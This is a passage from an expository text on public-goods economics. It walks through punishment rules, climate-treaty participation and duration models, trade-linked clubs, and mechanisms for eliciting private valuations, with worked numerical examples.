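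$$\text{target} + \alpha\,(\text{own shortfall} - \text{average shortfall}),$$

where the shortfall is the amount by which a person missed their last liability, and α is a fixed factor. Everyone always contributes their liability. The adjustments add up to zero, so the group as a whole still provides the efficient amount.

People who already contribute all their tokens cannot contribute more, so the token game has to change to make room for this. Suppose the pot multiplies only the first 40 tokens, and people can draw on savings. If one of the four contributes nothing, that person gains 6 at once and has a shortfall of 10, while the group's average shortfall is 2.5. With α = 1.6, the offender owes 22 tokens in the next round and the others owe 6 each. The pot still holds 40, so the offender loses 12 compared with normal play, which is just enough to deter someone with a δ of 0.5. In general,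 α has to be at least 0.8/δ. Once the offender has contributed the 22 tokens, all four go back to owing 10.

The three others gain 4 each from the punishment, so they have no reason to cancel it. The offender couldn't profit by bribing them to cancel it either, because the total payoff is already at its maximum. Heitzig and colleagues contrast this with tit for tat, in which players copy each other's last move, and two players who have started to punish each other would both gain by stopping. The Kyoto Protocol's rule has a related defect. It added 1.3 times a country's shortfall to its obligations in the next period and left other countries' obligations unchanged. Total cuts would then exceed the efficient amount, so all countries could again prefer a different agreement.

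The rule is also lenient towards mistakes. A person who forgets 2 tokens owes 2.4 more in the next round, and the others owe 0.8 less. A permanent collapse of cooperation would have cost each of them 6 tokens every round. Heitzig and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no individual or group gains by departing from the rule and no group can persuade the rest to abandon it.

The rule depends heavily on its assumptions. Everyone must see all contributions and discount the future at the same rate. An extra unit of contribution must cost every member the same, as it would for countries that trade emission permits in an efficient market. Members must also have agreed on targets beforehand, so the rule does not cover a country that never accepted one.

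The most delicate assumption is that contributions can take any value, however large or negative. If the offender in the example keeps refusing, the liability grows from 22 to 36, then 54 tokens. After three refusals in a row, the other three members are supposed to take tokens out of the pot, which in climate terms means emitting more than they would have without a treaty. Heitzig and colleagues say that such large values could cause problems in practice, though they expect them only after an irrationally large deviation. The rule suits small lapses among willing members much better than persistent free riding.

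### A higher floor

A legally enforced minimum contribution makes a collapse of cooperation less harmful, so it can raise the critical δ, as it did for the four people who value the good at 4 ln *G*. İriş finds the same with Cobb-Douglas preferences and with goods that private spending can replace to varying degrees. The harm to cooperation is usually greater when the voluntary agreement is more ambitious.

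A higher threshold does not mean that the minimum always lowers contributions. For the same four people, the most that each can be relied on to pay under the threat of reversion depends on their patience:

| δ | No minimum | Minimum of 2 | Payoffs, without / with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.55 | 2 | 5.75 / 6.32 |
| 0.45 | 3.15 | 2.62 | 6.98 / 6.78 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 3.25 | 7.09 / 7.01 |

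The minimum helps the impatient group, which could not have sustained 2 units on its own. It slightly harms the two more patient groups, but it would protect them if cooperation broke down, because it raises the payoff in the one-shot equilibrium from 4.55 to 6.32. That protection may be worth the small loss to a designer who is unsure whether the group will cooperate.

İriş accepts the general point. He assumes that the group has agreed on a voluntary level above the minimum, and says that compulsion helps where people cannot reach such an agreement or where the minimum exceeds what they could sustain voluntarily, as with most taxes. He also suggests a minimum that rises over time. This would weaken cooperation while the minimum was below the voluntary level and could help once it was higher. He speculates that patient members might cooperate in the meantime because they expect the later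 gains.

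## Agreements whose length depends on who joins

A legal minimum contribution needs an authority that can enforce it, and countries have none above them. Economists have studied climate treaties more closely than almost any other case in which nobody can exclude non-participants from the benefits. They usually assume that countries keep the promises they sign, so the only question is who signs. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* supports this assumption by citing a 2006 study by Breitmeier and colleagues, who concluded that most member states comply with most international environmental rules most of the time.

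### Why at most three countries join

In the standard model, each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose the emission cuts that maximise their total payoff, and each outsider does what is best for itself. Write $x_i$ for the cut that country *i* makes beyond what it would have made without a treaty. Harstad uses the payoff

$$u_i = c\sum_{j\neq i} x_j \;-\; \frac{b}{2}\,x_i^2,$$

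where *c* is the value to each country of a unit cut by another, and *b* determines how steeply the cost of cutting rises. An outsider's extra cut is zero. In a treaty with *m* members, another unit from one member is worth *c* to each of the other *m* − 1, so each member cuts by (*m* − 1)*c*/*b*.

A member who leaves saves the whole cost of its cut, which is (*m* − 1)²*c*²/2*b*. The others no longer take its interests into account, so each of them cuts by *c*/*b* less, and the leaver loses (*m* − 1)*c*²/*b*. Leaving therefore pays whenever *m* is greater than 3. The size of the stakes doesn't matter, because *c*²/*b* multiplies both the saving and the loss. In units of *c*²/*b*, the payoffs are:

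| Members before anyone leaves | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 72 |

In a world of ten countries, a treaty of three produces a total gain of 48, compared with 405 if all ten joined. Yet the average environmental treaty has 25 members, according to Harstad's lecture notes. Kolstad and Toman (2005) called this mismatch the "Paradox of International Agreements".

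The three-member result depends on the assumption that costs rise with the square of the cut. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, consider other powers. If the power is above 2, only two countries join. The number grows as the power falls toward 1, where costs are proportional to the cut, but slowly at first. With a power of 1.1, it is still only five.

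The result also depends on the remaining members staying in the treaty after someone leaves. Suppose instead that others may then leave too, and that nobody can rejoin. A treaty of four is unstable, because one member would leave and the other three would stay. A treaty of five is stable, because if one member left, a second would follow, and the first would end up outside a treaty of three, getting 6 instead of 8. By the same reasoning, a treaty of eight is also stable.

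### Signing for a short time and waiting

In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) found another reason for a country to join. In their model, countries reduce emissions by using less energy and by building green technology, such as wind farms, which is ready in the next period. A treaty can cap emissions for any number of periods but cannot say how much each member must invest. The members choose the treaty's length once they know who has joined.

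Members invest less just before a new negotiation. While a cap is in force, a country that builds a wind farm can use more energy under the same cap, so it keeps the benefit and invests as much as the members would collectively want. In the last period before a new negotiation, it expects its partners to take the wind farm into account and ask for a lower cap. Because of this hold-up problem, it invests only as much as it would without a treaty.

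Suppose everyone expects a certain group of countries to join. If they all do, they sign a long agreement, which keeps investment high. If one stays out, the others expect it to join at the next opportunity. They can either sign a permanent treaty without it or sign for one period and wait. If they wait, they invest little, and the resulting emissions harm every country, including the one that stayed out.

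Suppose that ten countries are expected to join, that δ is 0.9 and that the cost of green technology rises as steeply as the cost of using less energy. The last row of the table above then shows the payoffs from energy savings, relative to having no treaty. Green technology adds another 0.9 times those amounts, because it arrives a period later.

| | From energy savings | From green technology | Total for the period |
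|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | 40.5 | 36.45 | 76.95 |
| Staying out, if the other nine sign a long agreement | 72 | 64.8 | 136.8 |
| Staying out, if the other nine sign for one period | 72 | 0 | 72 |

The absentee would gain a great deal if the nine signed a long agreement, but it loses 4.95 if they sign a short one. The nine prefer the short one because it gives each of them 32 now and 76.95 in every later period, whereas a permanent treaty of nine would give each of them 60.8 a period. They give up 28.8 once to gain 16.15 in every later period.

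The punishers therefore have no reason to cancel the penalty, unlike the four token players after contributions collapse. The penalty also doesn't require anyone to hold a grudge, because Battaglini and Harstad consider only Markov-perfect equilibria, in which people respond only to what still affects their payoffs.

### How large the treaty can be

Let χ be the cost of green technology relative to the cost of using less energy, in the sense of how steeply each rises. A treaty of more than three members has to satisfy two conditions. The other members must prefer waiting to a permanent treaty without the absentee, which requires

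$$m \;\le\; 1+\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{\dfrac{\chi+\delta}{\chi+1}}}.$$

And the absentee must prefer joining to staying out while they wait, which requires

$$m \;\le\; 3+\frac{2\delta}{\chi-\delta}$$

if χ is greater than δ. If χ is δ or less, the absentee would rather join a treaty of any size. With δ = 0.9, the limits in whole countries are:

| Cost ratio χ | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
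| The others will wait | 30 | 39 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| The absentee would rather join | no limit | 39 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| Largest treaty | 30 | 39 | 21 | 6 | 4 |

When technology is cheap, countries rely on it heavily, so members lose a lot by waiting through a period of low investment. A large group will not accept that loss to gain one more member. When technology is expensive, waiting does little harm, but the penalty for leaving is also small, so only a small treaty can keep its members. Treaty size also depends on patience. With a discount factor δ of 0.5, the largest treaty possible at any cost ratio has seven members.

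If the treaty could also fix investment, the limit would go back to three, because members who signed for one period would still invest properly and their waiting would not hurt the absentee. The limit would also be three if the treaty's length were fixed in advance. Harstad therefore advises letting members choose the length after they have joined, and warns that closely controlling green investment could backfire.

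The formulas give the largest possible treaty but do not predict its actual size. With χ = 1, any size from two to 21 is an equilibrium, and the outcome depends on what countries expect. Harstad suggests that likely members could announce a target.

The penalty also requires that countries can commit for a long time. If they can sign for at most ten periods, the limit of 21 falls to 14. It falls to nine if they can sign for at most five periods, and to four if they can sign for at most two. With a maximum of one period, the limit is three, because renegotiation then comes after one period whether or not a prospective member stays out. Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, notes that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement both have five-year commitment periods. If a period in the model is about five years, these are one-period agreements, and the model does not explain why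 so many countries joined them.

### Technology that arrives quickly

The penalty works because the wind farm isn't ready until after the next negotiation. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Eichner and Kollenbach add a second technology that is ready in the same period a country pays for it. A member invests fully in this technology even under a one-period agreement, because the current cap still applies when it comes into use. The more countries rely on it, the less a country that stays out loses when the others sign for one period.

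Even an expensive fast technology can reduce the size of the largest treaty. With δ = 0.9 and a cost ratio of 1 for the slow technology, the largest treaty has 21 members if there is no fast technology. Adding a fast technology with a cost ratio of 10 reduces this to 11, and one with a cost ratio of 1 reduces it to four. If the fast technology's ratio is below about 0.65, no more than three countries join. The effect is weaker where the slow technology is cheap. If its cost ratio is 0.5, a fast technology with a ratio of 10 leaves the limit at about 30, although one with a ratio of 1 still lowers it to 14.

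Eichner and Kollenbach treat a period as five or ten years, partly because warming peaks some time after the emissions that cause it. Solar and onshore wind plants take less than two years to build, while large dams take five to ten on average and offshore wind farms take four to 13. Electricity from solar and onshore wind was also cheaper in 2019, at $57 and $50 per megawatt-hour, compared with $89 from offshore wind. Hold-up therefore seems to be a weak penalty in practice, at least for electricity.

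### Delay as the only penalty

Another way to discourage countries from staying out is to delay action until the group is complete. In Kováč and Schmidt's *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (2019), which leaves out technology, countries can sign one agreement that binds its members permanently. If they don't sign it in one period, nobody cuts emissions in that period, and they negotiate again in the next.

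The same rules can be applied to the token game. Suppose only three of the four people turn up. If they sign, each gets 12 in every round. If they wait for the fourth, each gets 10 now and 16 in every later round, which is better if δ is above one third. The absentee then gets 10 in this round instead of 22, and 16 afterwards, so it is better to turn up at once. When each token returns *a* to everyone, an agreement of *k* people can form in this way if

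$$\frac{1}{a}\;\le\;k\;<\;\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

At a return of 0.4, a δ of 0.9 allows an agreement among up to 12 people, while only three would join if they had a single chance to sign. In the four-person game, the threat to stop contributing forever requires a δ of at least 0.5, whereas delay requires only one third because nobody can cheat after signing under these agreements.

An agreement of three is still possible if everyone knows which three will sign. Kováč and Schmidt also consider the case where chance decides who is asked to join in each round. If talks fail today, a person asked to sign an agreement of three then has a one-in-four chance of being the free rider next time. They would get 14.5 on average from next round's agreement, compared with 12 for signing now. In the token game, people with a δ above 0.44 would therefore refuse to sign as one of three. The hope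 of free riding later usually undermines agreements, but here it leaves an agreement of four as the only one that can form.

The result depends on what happens during the delay. If the three could sign for one round while they waited, the absentee would get 22 now and 16 afterwards, and would gain by staying out. Battaglini and Harstad allow such short agreements, so they need the loss of investment as a penalty. Kováč and Schmidt also allow them, under slightly different negotiating rules, and find that short agreements can increase participation in the long one. They accept that such models are sensitive to these details, and suggest that real negotiations may be equally sensitive.

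### What countries expect from the next round

All these penalties depend on the belief that talks will succeed next time. Karp and Sakamoto study this belief in a model where no agreement binds anyone for more than one period. Any country can reopen negotiations, which then lead to one of the possible agreements at random. They argue that a large agreement needs "sober optimism", the understanding that success is possible but hard to achieve.

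For example, in a ten-person token game with a return of 0.4 and a δ of 0.9, negotiations under Karp and Sakamoto's rules end with either three members or all ten. An agreement of three lasts one round, because its members would rather try again. Suppose nine people have joined and the tenth is considering staying out. If a fresh negotiation has less than about a 30 per cent chance of bringing in all ten, the nine will settle for what they have, and the tenth can free ride for ever. If the chance is above about 75 per cent, the tenth can free ride for a round and count on a full agreement soon afterwards. Full cooperation is therefore possible only when the chance lies between these figures.

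Talks before the negotiation can therefore affect the outcome by changing what countries expect. Expectations also make the theory hard to test, because an observer of a failed negotiation cannot easily tell whether the countries were too pessimistic, too optimistic or unlucky.

### Agreements that can only grow

In Kováč and Schmidt's model, an agreement closes to new members once it is signed. In *Global Climate Cooperation without Sanctions* (Okada 2022), countries outside the agreement can join in each round if all old and new members approve. Members can pay one another and cannot leave.

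Okada proves that if countries are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which all of them join in the first round. Suppose one of the token players stays out. The other three may refuse to go ahead, so the absentee only causes a delay. Or they may sign and admit the absentee later. The four can earn 64 tokens a round in total, so if the absentee gets more than 16 a round in the full agreement, the others average less than 16. The other three, if patient, would then rather wait for a full agreement on equal terms. They sign without the absentee only if the later terms favour them, which leaves the absentee worse off in the long run.

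If countries are impatient, they still all join after a finite number of rounds, provided that merging two groups always raises their total payoff. In the four-player token game, an agreement among three players gives all four a total of 58 tokens a round, 22 of which go to the outsider. Admitting the outsider raises the total to 64, which leaves 6 more tokens to share. Dixit and Olson objected to the Coase theorem because people can stay away from the bargaining. In Okada's model they can stay away for a time, but the members can always gain by bringing them in.

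Okada's agreement requires a commitment to stay that governments rarely make. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, when it found compliance costly. If countries could leave the agreement, a member could withdraw and demand better terms for returning.

### Excluding outsiders from something else

Countries cannot exclude an outsider from the benefits of a stable climate, but they can restrict its exports to them. Scott Barrett showed in 1997 that the threat of trade sanctions can lead more countries to join an environmental treaty. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a group of countries that adopt a common carbon price and put a tariff on imports from non-members. If the threat works, all countries join and nobody pays the tariff. Nordhaus calls the club an idealised solution that will never exist in its pure form.

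He assumes that all countries have agreed beforehand not to retaliate against the club's tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, object that this promise is not credible, because countries refrain from imposing tariffs for fear of tariffs in return. If outsiders can retaliate, a country that joins gains free trade with the members but loses it with the outsiders.

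In their experiment, a player who did not contribute to the public good kept 5, and each contribution paid 2 to everyone. That is the same ratio as in the token game, and Barrett and Dannenberg calculate that a treaty without a link to trade would have three members, however large the group. Contributing costs a player 3 on balance. Let *g* be what a country gains from free trade with one partner instead of tariffs on both sides. If *k* of the other *N* − 1 countries have joined, joining pays when

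$$g\,\bigl[\,2k-(N-1)\,\bigr]\;\ge\;3.$$

A country never gains from joining until more than half of the others have joined. Among ten countries with *g* = 1, it gains once six others are in. With *g* = 0.5 it takes eight, and if *g* is less than a third it never gains. Where trade is valuable enough, everyone joining and nobody joining are both equilibria. A club with too few members to make joining worthwhile for the rest restricts trade without attracting them.

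If outsiders can't retaliate, joining becomes more attractive because members gain from their own tariffs. Joining can then be a country's best choice whatever the others do. In other cases, only some countries join, or none do, or the outcome again depends on expectations.

Barrett and Dannenberg had groups vote on whether to link trade to the public good. Under one rule, a single vote in favour committed the whole group to the linked game. Under the other, a threshold rule, the link took effect only if the number of votes in favour passed the tipping point. Groups attempted the link less often under the threshold rule, but when they did, they coordinated on full cooperation more reliably. On balance, they earned more under that rule, especially when trade was worth little relative to the public good.

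Okada points out that sanctions also create a free-rider problem, because each member would rather let the others impose them. Sanctions may start a trade war as well.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the main example of a treaty that overcame these difficulties. It bans trade in ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) between members and non-members, and it required a minimum number of countries to join before it took effect. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner, who found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify because of the trade restriction. No climate agreement has included a similar restriction, although negotiators considered several options for one in an early draft of the Paris Agreement.

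## When the designer does not know what people value

The punishments, treaty lengths and tariffs described so far assume that everyone knows what everyone else gains from the good. In practice, people can profit by hiding their valuations. A Lindahl mechanism charges Ann 2 because she values *y* units at 2 ln *y*. If she claims to value them at only ln *y*, her bill falls to 1 and the amount of the good falls from 5 to 4, which raises her payoff from 4.219 to 4.773. She does best by claiming that the good is worthless to her. She then pays nothing, benefits from the 3 units Ben pays for and gets 5.197, the same payoff as if she had stayed out.

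### How much one report can change

Ann will report a high valuation only if doing so gets her something, such as a better chance that the group provides the good. In a large group, one person's report hardly changes that chance.

Suppose that each member of a group values a year of radio service at either 12 or 4, with equal probability. The designer knows these odds, but only the member knows their own valuation. The service costs 5 per member whatever the group's size, because a larger group wants a larger service. The average valuation is 8, so a large group should almost always have the service. Any member may refuse to take part, and then nobody gets it.

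Let *H* be the probability that the group gets the service when a particular member reports 12, and *L* the probability when that member reports 4. A member who values the service at 4 will pay at most 4*L* on average. One who values it at 12 could claim 4 and gain 12*L* − 4*L* = 8*L*. An honest report has to leave them at least as much, so they will pay at most 12*H* − 8*L*. The average payment is then at most 6*H* − 2*L*, and the average cost per member is 5(*H* + *L*)/2. Payments cover the cost only if

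$$H \;\ge\; \tfrac{9}{7}\,L.$$

Reporting 12 instead of 4 must therefore raise the chance of getting the service by at least 29 per cent. This is easy with two members. If they get the service unless both report 4, reporting 12 raises the chance from one half to certainty. With a hundred members, one report rarely changes the outcome, so the designer can meet the condition only by refusing the service unless unusually many members report 12.

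| Members | Chance that the service is worth its cost | Highest chance that the group gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 94% | 85% |
| 10 | 99% | 76% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 26% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.01% |

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved the general result. If everyone must agree to a yes-or-no decision, and people's valuations are private and independent, the probability that the group approves an efficient project goes to zero as the group grows, under very mild conditions. In the radio example, this happens only if the cost grows with the group. If the service cost 20 regardless of group size, a hundred members could pay 0.20 each and nobody would object.

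The calculation also makes participation as easy as it can be, because one refusal cancels the service. Segal and Whinston (2013), in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, state the condition more generally. If person *i* refuses, the others settle on some decision $\hat{x}_i$, and person *i* receives a payment $\hat{t}_i$, which may be zero. Taking part must then be worth at least

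$$E\bigl[\,v_i(\hat{x}_i,\theta_i)+\hat{t}_i\,\bigr],$$

where $\theta_i$ is the person's private information and $v_i$ is the value of the decision to them. If $\hat{x}_i$ is "no service", this is individual rationality. If the others go ahead anyway, it is the voluntary participation condition, and the designer can collect even less. Segal and Whinston give conditions under which no bargaining procedure is always efficient, and Mailath and Postlewaite's setting is one of the cases they cover.

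### Charging at the door

If the designer can scramble the signal, a member's payment can decide whether that member gets the service, even if it barely affects the group's decision. In a large group, about half the members value the service at 12, and a fee of 10 from each of them covers the cost of 5 for every member of the group. Nobody has a reason to lie about their value, because each member buys access if it is worth more to them than the fee.

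The other half get nothing, although letting them listen would cost nothing. A cheaper ticket can let them in for part of the year. Suppose the designer sells full access for 8 and access for half the year for 2. Members who value a full year at 4 buy the half-year ticket and break even. Those who value it at 12 gain 4 from either ticket, so they are willing to buy full access. Revenue is again 5 per head. Giving the low-value members any more access would tempt the others to buy the cheaper ticket, and revenue would no longer cover the cost.

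| Scheme in a large group | Average gain per member |
|---|---|
| Everyone must pay 5 and everyone listens | 3 |
| Full access for 8, half a year for 2 | 2 |
| Full access for 10 | 1 |
| No compulsion and no exclusion, one year only | close to 0 |

Norman (2004), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, studies the best mechanism for excludable goods when preferences are private. In a large group, providing a fixed amount of the good and charging fixed user fees does nearly as well as the best mechanism. If people's preferences can't be inferred from their names, this amounts to average-cost pricing, like the fee of 10.

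Exclusion may itself be expensive. Gravel and Poitevin (2019), in *Optimal provision of a public good with costly exclusion*, assume that giving two groups different amounts of a good means paying for both amounts separately, as if a town built a small park for everyone and a large one for some. People have the same preferences but differ in how much they can contribute, and the authority does not fully know how much each person can contribute. Even so, the best policy often includes providing different amounts. This is more likely when incomes differ a lot or when the authority cares strongly about inequality.

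Online collectives have the same problem. One example is the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that pools money under rules written into smart contracts. In 2021 more than 17,000 people formed a DAO and raised over $47 million to bid for an original copy of the United States Constitution, but narrowly lost. Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Less-excludable Mechanism for DAOs in Public Good Auctions*, start from an existing rule that makes honest bidding each member's best choice. The rule selects the largest group whose members would each pay an equal share of the price, charges them that share and excludes everyone else.

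Chen and Zhou give an example with nine members whose valuations are 100, 90 and so on down to 20. If the collective wins an auction at a price of 256, seven members pay about 36.60 each, and the members who value the item at 30 and 20 get no access. If those two bid as one, they can offer 40 together. The price is then split into eight shares of 32, the pair pay 16 each, and all nine members get access. Grouping the two also lets the collective bid 320 instead of 300. Chen and Zhou work out the best grouping assuming that members report their true valuations. For members who care whether the others get access, they also propose a mechanism with partial access, such as free entry to a museum for several months a year. Both changes reduce exclusion, but full access for every member remains an open problem in their setting.

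A group that provides several goods can shut out fewer people by selling them together. Suppose there are two radio services, each costing 5 per head. Half the members value each service at 4 and half at 12, and each member's two valuations are independent. If the group charges 10 for each service separately, half the members are excluded from each. If it sells the pair for 13.33, only the quarter who value both at 4 are excluded, and the average gain per member rises from 2 to 4. Fang and Norman (2008), in *Optimal Provision of Multiple Excludable Public Goods*, prove for a class of problems with two possible valuations that bundling reduces exclusion, and that it can raise the chance of provision in a large group from zero to one. Bundling works because a person's average valuation of several goods varies less than their valuation of one. A good that the group provides every year allows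 the same averaging over time.

### The same service every year

Suppose the radio group decides every year, and each member's valuation changes independently from year to year. The designer provides the service and bills everyone 5. A member who values this year's service at 4 loses 1 by paying, but can expect to gain 3 a year in later years. Whether that future gain is enough to make the member pay depends on what happens to a member who stops paying.

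| Member who stops paying | Lowest δ at which everyone pays |
|---|---|
| loses the service at once and for ever | 0.25 |
| keeps it this year and loses it from next year | 0.625 |
| keeps it for ever because the others carry on | none |

The figure 0.25 is the δ at which future gains, worth 3δ/(1 − δ), equal the loss of 1. In the middle row, the member saves the whole bill of 5 this year, so future gains must be worth at least 5.

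A designer who can scramble the signal can choose either of the top two rows, and with patient members achieves the full average gain of 3, compared with 2 from the best pair of tickets in a single year. Without exclusion, the middle row is still available if the whole group stops paying once one member does. A large group without exclusion almost never gets the service in a single year. If the service repeats and members have a δ of at least 0.625, everyone in the group can have it every year without the designer learning who values it at 12. This relies on the threat to end a service that everyone else wants, and that threat is as open to doubt as the collapse in the token game.

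The designer could bill everyone equally because a large group wants the service every year. In smaller groups the right decision depends on people's valuations, and a mechanism also has to get people to report them honestly and divide the cost. In 1994 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem for games in which people see only imperfect public signals of what others do, and it extends to private valuations. The group lowers a person's later payoffs and raises somebody else's instead of charging that person for a report. If people are patient, the adjustments each round can be small and waste little value.

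Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, use payments to build a mechanism that is efficient, balances its budget in every period and makes honesty each person's best choice if the others are honest. It extends d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's one-shot mechanism, which works only when participation is mandatory. Each person receives or pays the amount by which their report changes what the other members can expect to gain, now and later. Athey and Segal also show that people will stay in voluntarily if they are patient and their valuations keep changing, so that current valuations are little help in predicting those in the distant future.

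### Limiting how often people can exaggerate

Money isn't essential if a person's reports in one round can limit their reports in another. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005, in print 2007), Jackson and Sonnenschein consider two people choosing between *a* and *b*. Each prefers one option, either strongly (a difference of 2) or mildly (a difference of 1), and each person's four possible preferences are equally likely. They would like to pick the option with the larger total value. In a single decision nobody would admit to a mild preference, so they can only vote and toss a coin when they disagree. One decision in eight then goes to the person who cares less.

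Now suppose they face 100 such decisions, and each person must report "strongly *a*", "mildly *a*", "mildly *b*" and "strongly *b*" exactly 25 times each. Someone who reports a strong preference on a minor matter has one fewer strong report left for a matter they care about, so people do best to be as honest as the quota allows. They will still have to misreport some preferences, because they will rarely have exactly 25 cases of each kind. On average, a person has to misreport their preference on about 7 of the 100 decisions, or on about 70 if there are 10,000 decisions.

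Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that this works for any decision rule that is efficient on average, judged before people know their own preferences. As the number of linked decisions grows, the share of forced lies shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number, and payoffs in every equilibrium come close to the intended ones. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosened an incorrect bound in the original paper's definition of honesty, and the theorem holds with this correction. The result also holds when the decisions are made one after another, if there are enough of them and people are patient.

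Jackson and Sonnenschein handle participation by letting each person see the results and then accept or reject the whole package. If anyone rejects it, a default outcome applies to every decision. The argument fails if people can withdraw from single decisions, because they could opt out of only those that went against them. If the default is not to provide the public good, one person's refusal would cancel it in every round, and the others might again not go along with that.

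Under a quota, reporting a high value now leaves a person fewer such reports for later, and points can work the same way. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022), two users at a time compete for something only one can have, such as the right of way at a junction. A user who gives way earns points and can bid them later, when a delay would matter more. American food banks already bid for donated food similarly, using artificial "shares". These schemes ration things that one person's use denies to others, so nobody can free ride on a rival's success. With a public good, a person can save their points and still enjoy what others' points have bought.

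### Charging people for their effect on others

Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, extend Clarke's pivotal mechanism to decisions over many periods, with private information that can change over time. In each period:

1. Each person privately learns their current valuations and reports them.
2. The designer works out the best plan for the whole group, now and in future.
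3. For each person, the designer also works out the best plan for everyone else, as if that person were absent.
4. The group follows the plan for everyone. Each person pays the amount by which it leaves the others worse off than the plan made without them, counting future effects.

Suppose a council will build a footpath and street lamps out of its own budget, one this year and the other next year, and δ is 0.9. Each project brings a one-time benefit in the year it opens.

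| | Footpath | Lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | 10 | 0 |
| Emil | 2 | 5 |
| Farid | 0 | 6 |

The footpath is worth 12 in total and the lamps 11, so the footpath comes first. Without Dora, the lamps would come first, and Emil and Farid would get benefits worth 11 now and 2 next year, or 12.8 today. With her, they get 2 now and 11 next year, or 11.9 today. Dora therefore pays the difference, 0.9. A one-shot mechanism that ignored next year would charge her 9. Emil and Farid pay nothing, because the order would be the same without either of them.

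Bergemann and Välimäki state exactly what a leaver gets. After any history, a person may opt out permanently. The designer then follows the plan that is best for the remaining people, and the leaver receives whatever that plan happens to bring them. If $a^{*}_{-i,s}$ is the decision under that plan in period *s*, the mechanism must give person *i* at least

$$O_i \;=\; E\sum_{s\ge t}\delta^{\,s-t}\,v_i\bigl(a^{*}_{-i,s},\,\theta_{i,s}\bigr)$$

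from every period *t* onwards. If Dora leaves, the council builds the lamps first, but she can still use the footpath next year, which is worth 9 to her today. If she stays, she gets 10 − 0.9 = 9.1.

This is the voluntary participation condition applied in every period, and the mechanism meets it at any discount factor. The whole group could always adopt the plan made without person *i*, so the total value of the best plan for everyone is at least what that plan is worth to the others plus what it is worth to person *i*. Each person's payoff in the mechanism equals what they add to the total value, so it is never less than $O_i$.

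Saijo and Yamato's theorems still hold because the council pays for the works. Dora's 0.9 falls far short of their cost. If the members had to raise the money themselves, the charges would usually be too low, as they were when Clarke's mechanism collected 16 tokens for a 40-token project. If that project cost 30, any three people's valuations would be enough to justify it, so all four would pay nothing. A mechanism can therefore remove every reason to stay out, without relying on patience or exclusion, if an outsider pays. Athey and Segal's mechanism needs no outside money, but people stay in it only if they have enough future gains to lose.

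### Artificial credits for a shared good

Quotas like Jackson and Sonnenschein's require the designer to know how often people have each valuation. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, from November 2025, replaces the quota with a budget of credits and does not require the designer to know this.

In a version of its telescope example, four research groups share a telescope that can run on 40 of the next 100 nights, and any number of groups can use a night's data. Each group starts with 10 credits. Every night the groups report what the data would be worth to them, and the designer applies a one-shot mechanism for a good that costs 1, collecting credits instead of money. The groups together spend at least 1 credit on each night used, so their 40 credits cover at most 40 nights.

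Leftover credits are worthless, so a group that reported its true value in units of its own choosing might spend too fast or too slowly. In the equilibrium the paper studies, each group multiplies its true value by a constant, chosen so that its credits last until about the end. If truthful reporting is the best strategy in the one-shot mechanism, a group can gain at most a negligible amount per night by using a different strategy.

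One mechanism with this property shares the cost equally among the largest set of groups whose reported values each cover an equal share, like the rule for online collectives. If the reports are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two groups pay half a credit each and get the data. The other two get nothing, although sharing the data with them would cost nothing. If the reports are just below 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, nobody gets the data, although the reports add up to more than 2.

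The paper judges the outcome by whether some of the groups could do better alone. With four groups, no subset using only its own share of the nights could give every member more than about 2.08 times what it gets now, apart from an error that vanishes as the number of nights grows. The factor is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, and it rises to 2.9 for ten groups and 5.2 for a hundred. The guarantee is therefore weak when there are many groups, and the paper proves that a better analysis could not strengthen it for mechanisms of this kind.

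Exclusion gives groups a reason to report truthfully here. The paper also considers a rule without exclusion, under which every group gets the data and pays in proportion to its report whenever the reports total at least 1. The outcome is better under this rule, since no subset of groups could do more than negligibly better alone. But it is an equilibrium only if software restricts each group to reporting a constant multiple of its true value. Otherwise, a group would understate its value on nights when the others valued the data highly and save its credits for nights when they did not.

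The credits serve the same purpose as money in a one-shot mechanism, and they have value only because they can be spent in later rounds. Repetition therefore removes the need for money, but exclusion is still necessary for honest reports. The model also leaves out who pays for the telescope, since the number of nights is fixed in advance.

### When past reports add nothing

Repeated use can also reveal information that the designer would rather hide. In an example from *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, a seller knows whether demand is low or high, and a buyer doesn't. The buyer's valuation is 1/2 or 1, and the higher one is more likely when demand is high. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 3/2 when it is high. In a single round, either type of buyer is just willing to accept, because the expected price equals their valuation. If the state of demand stays the same,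 a buyer who has paid 3/2 once knows the next price will also be 3/2 and doesn't buy again.

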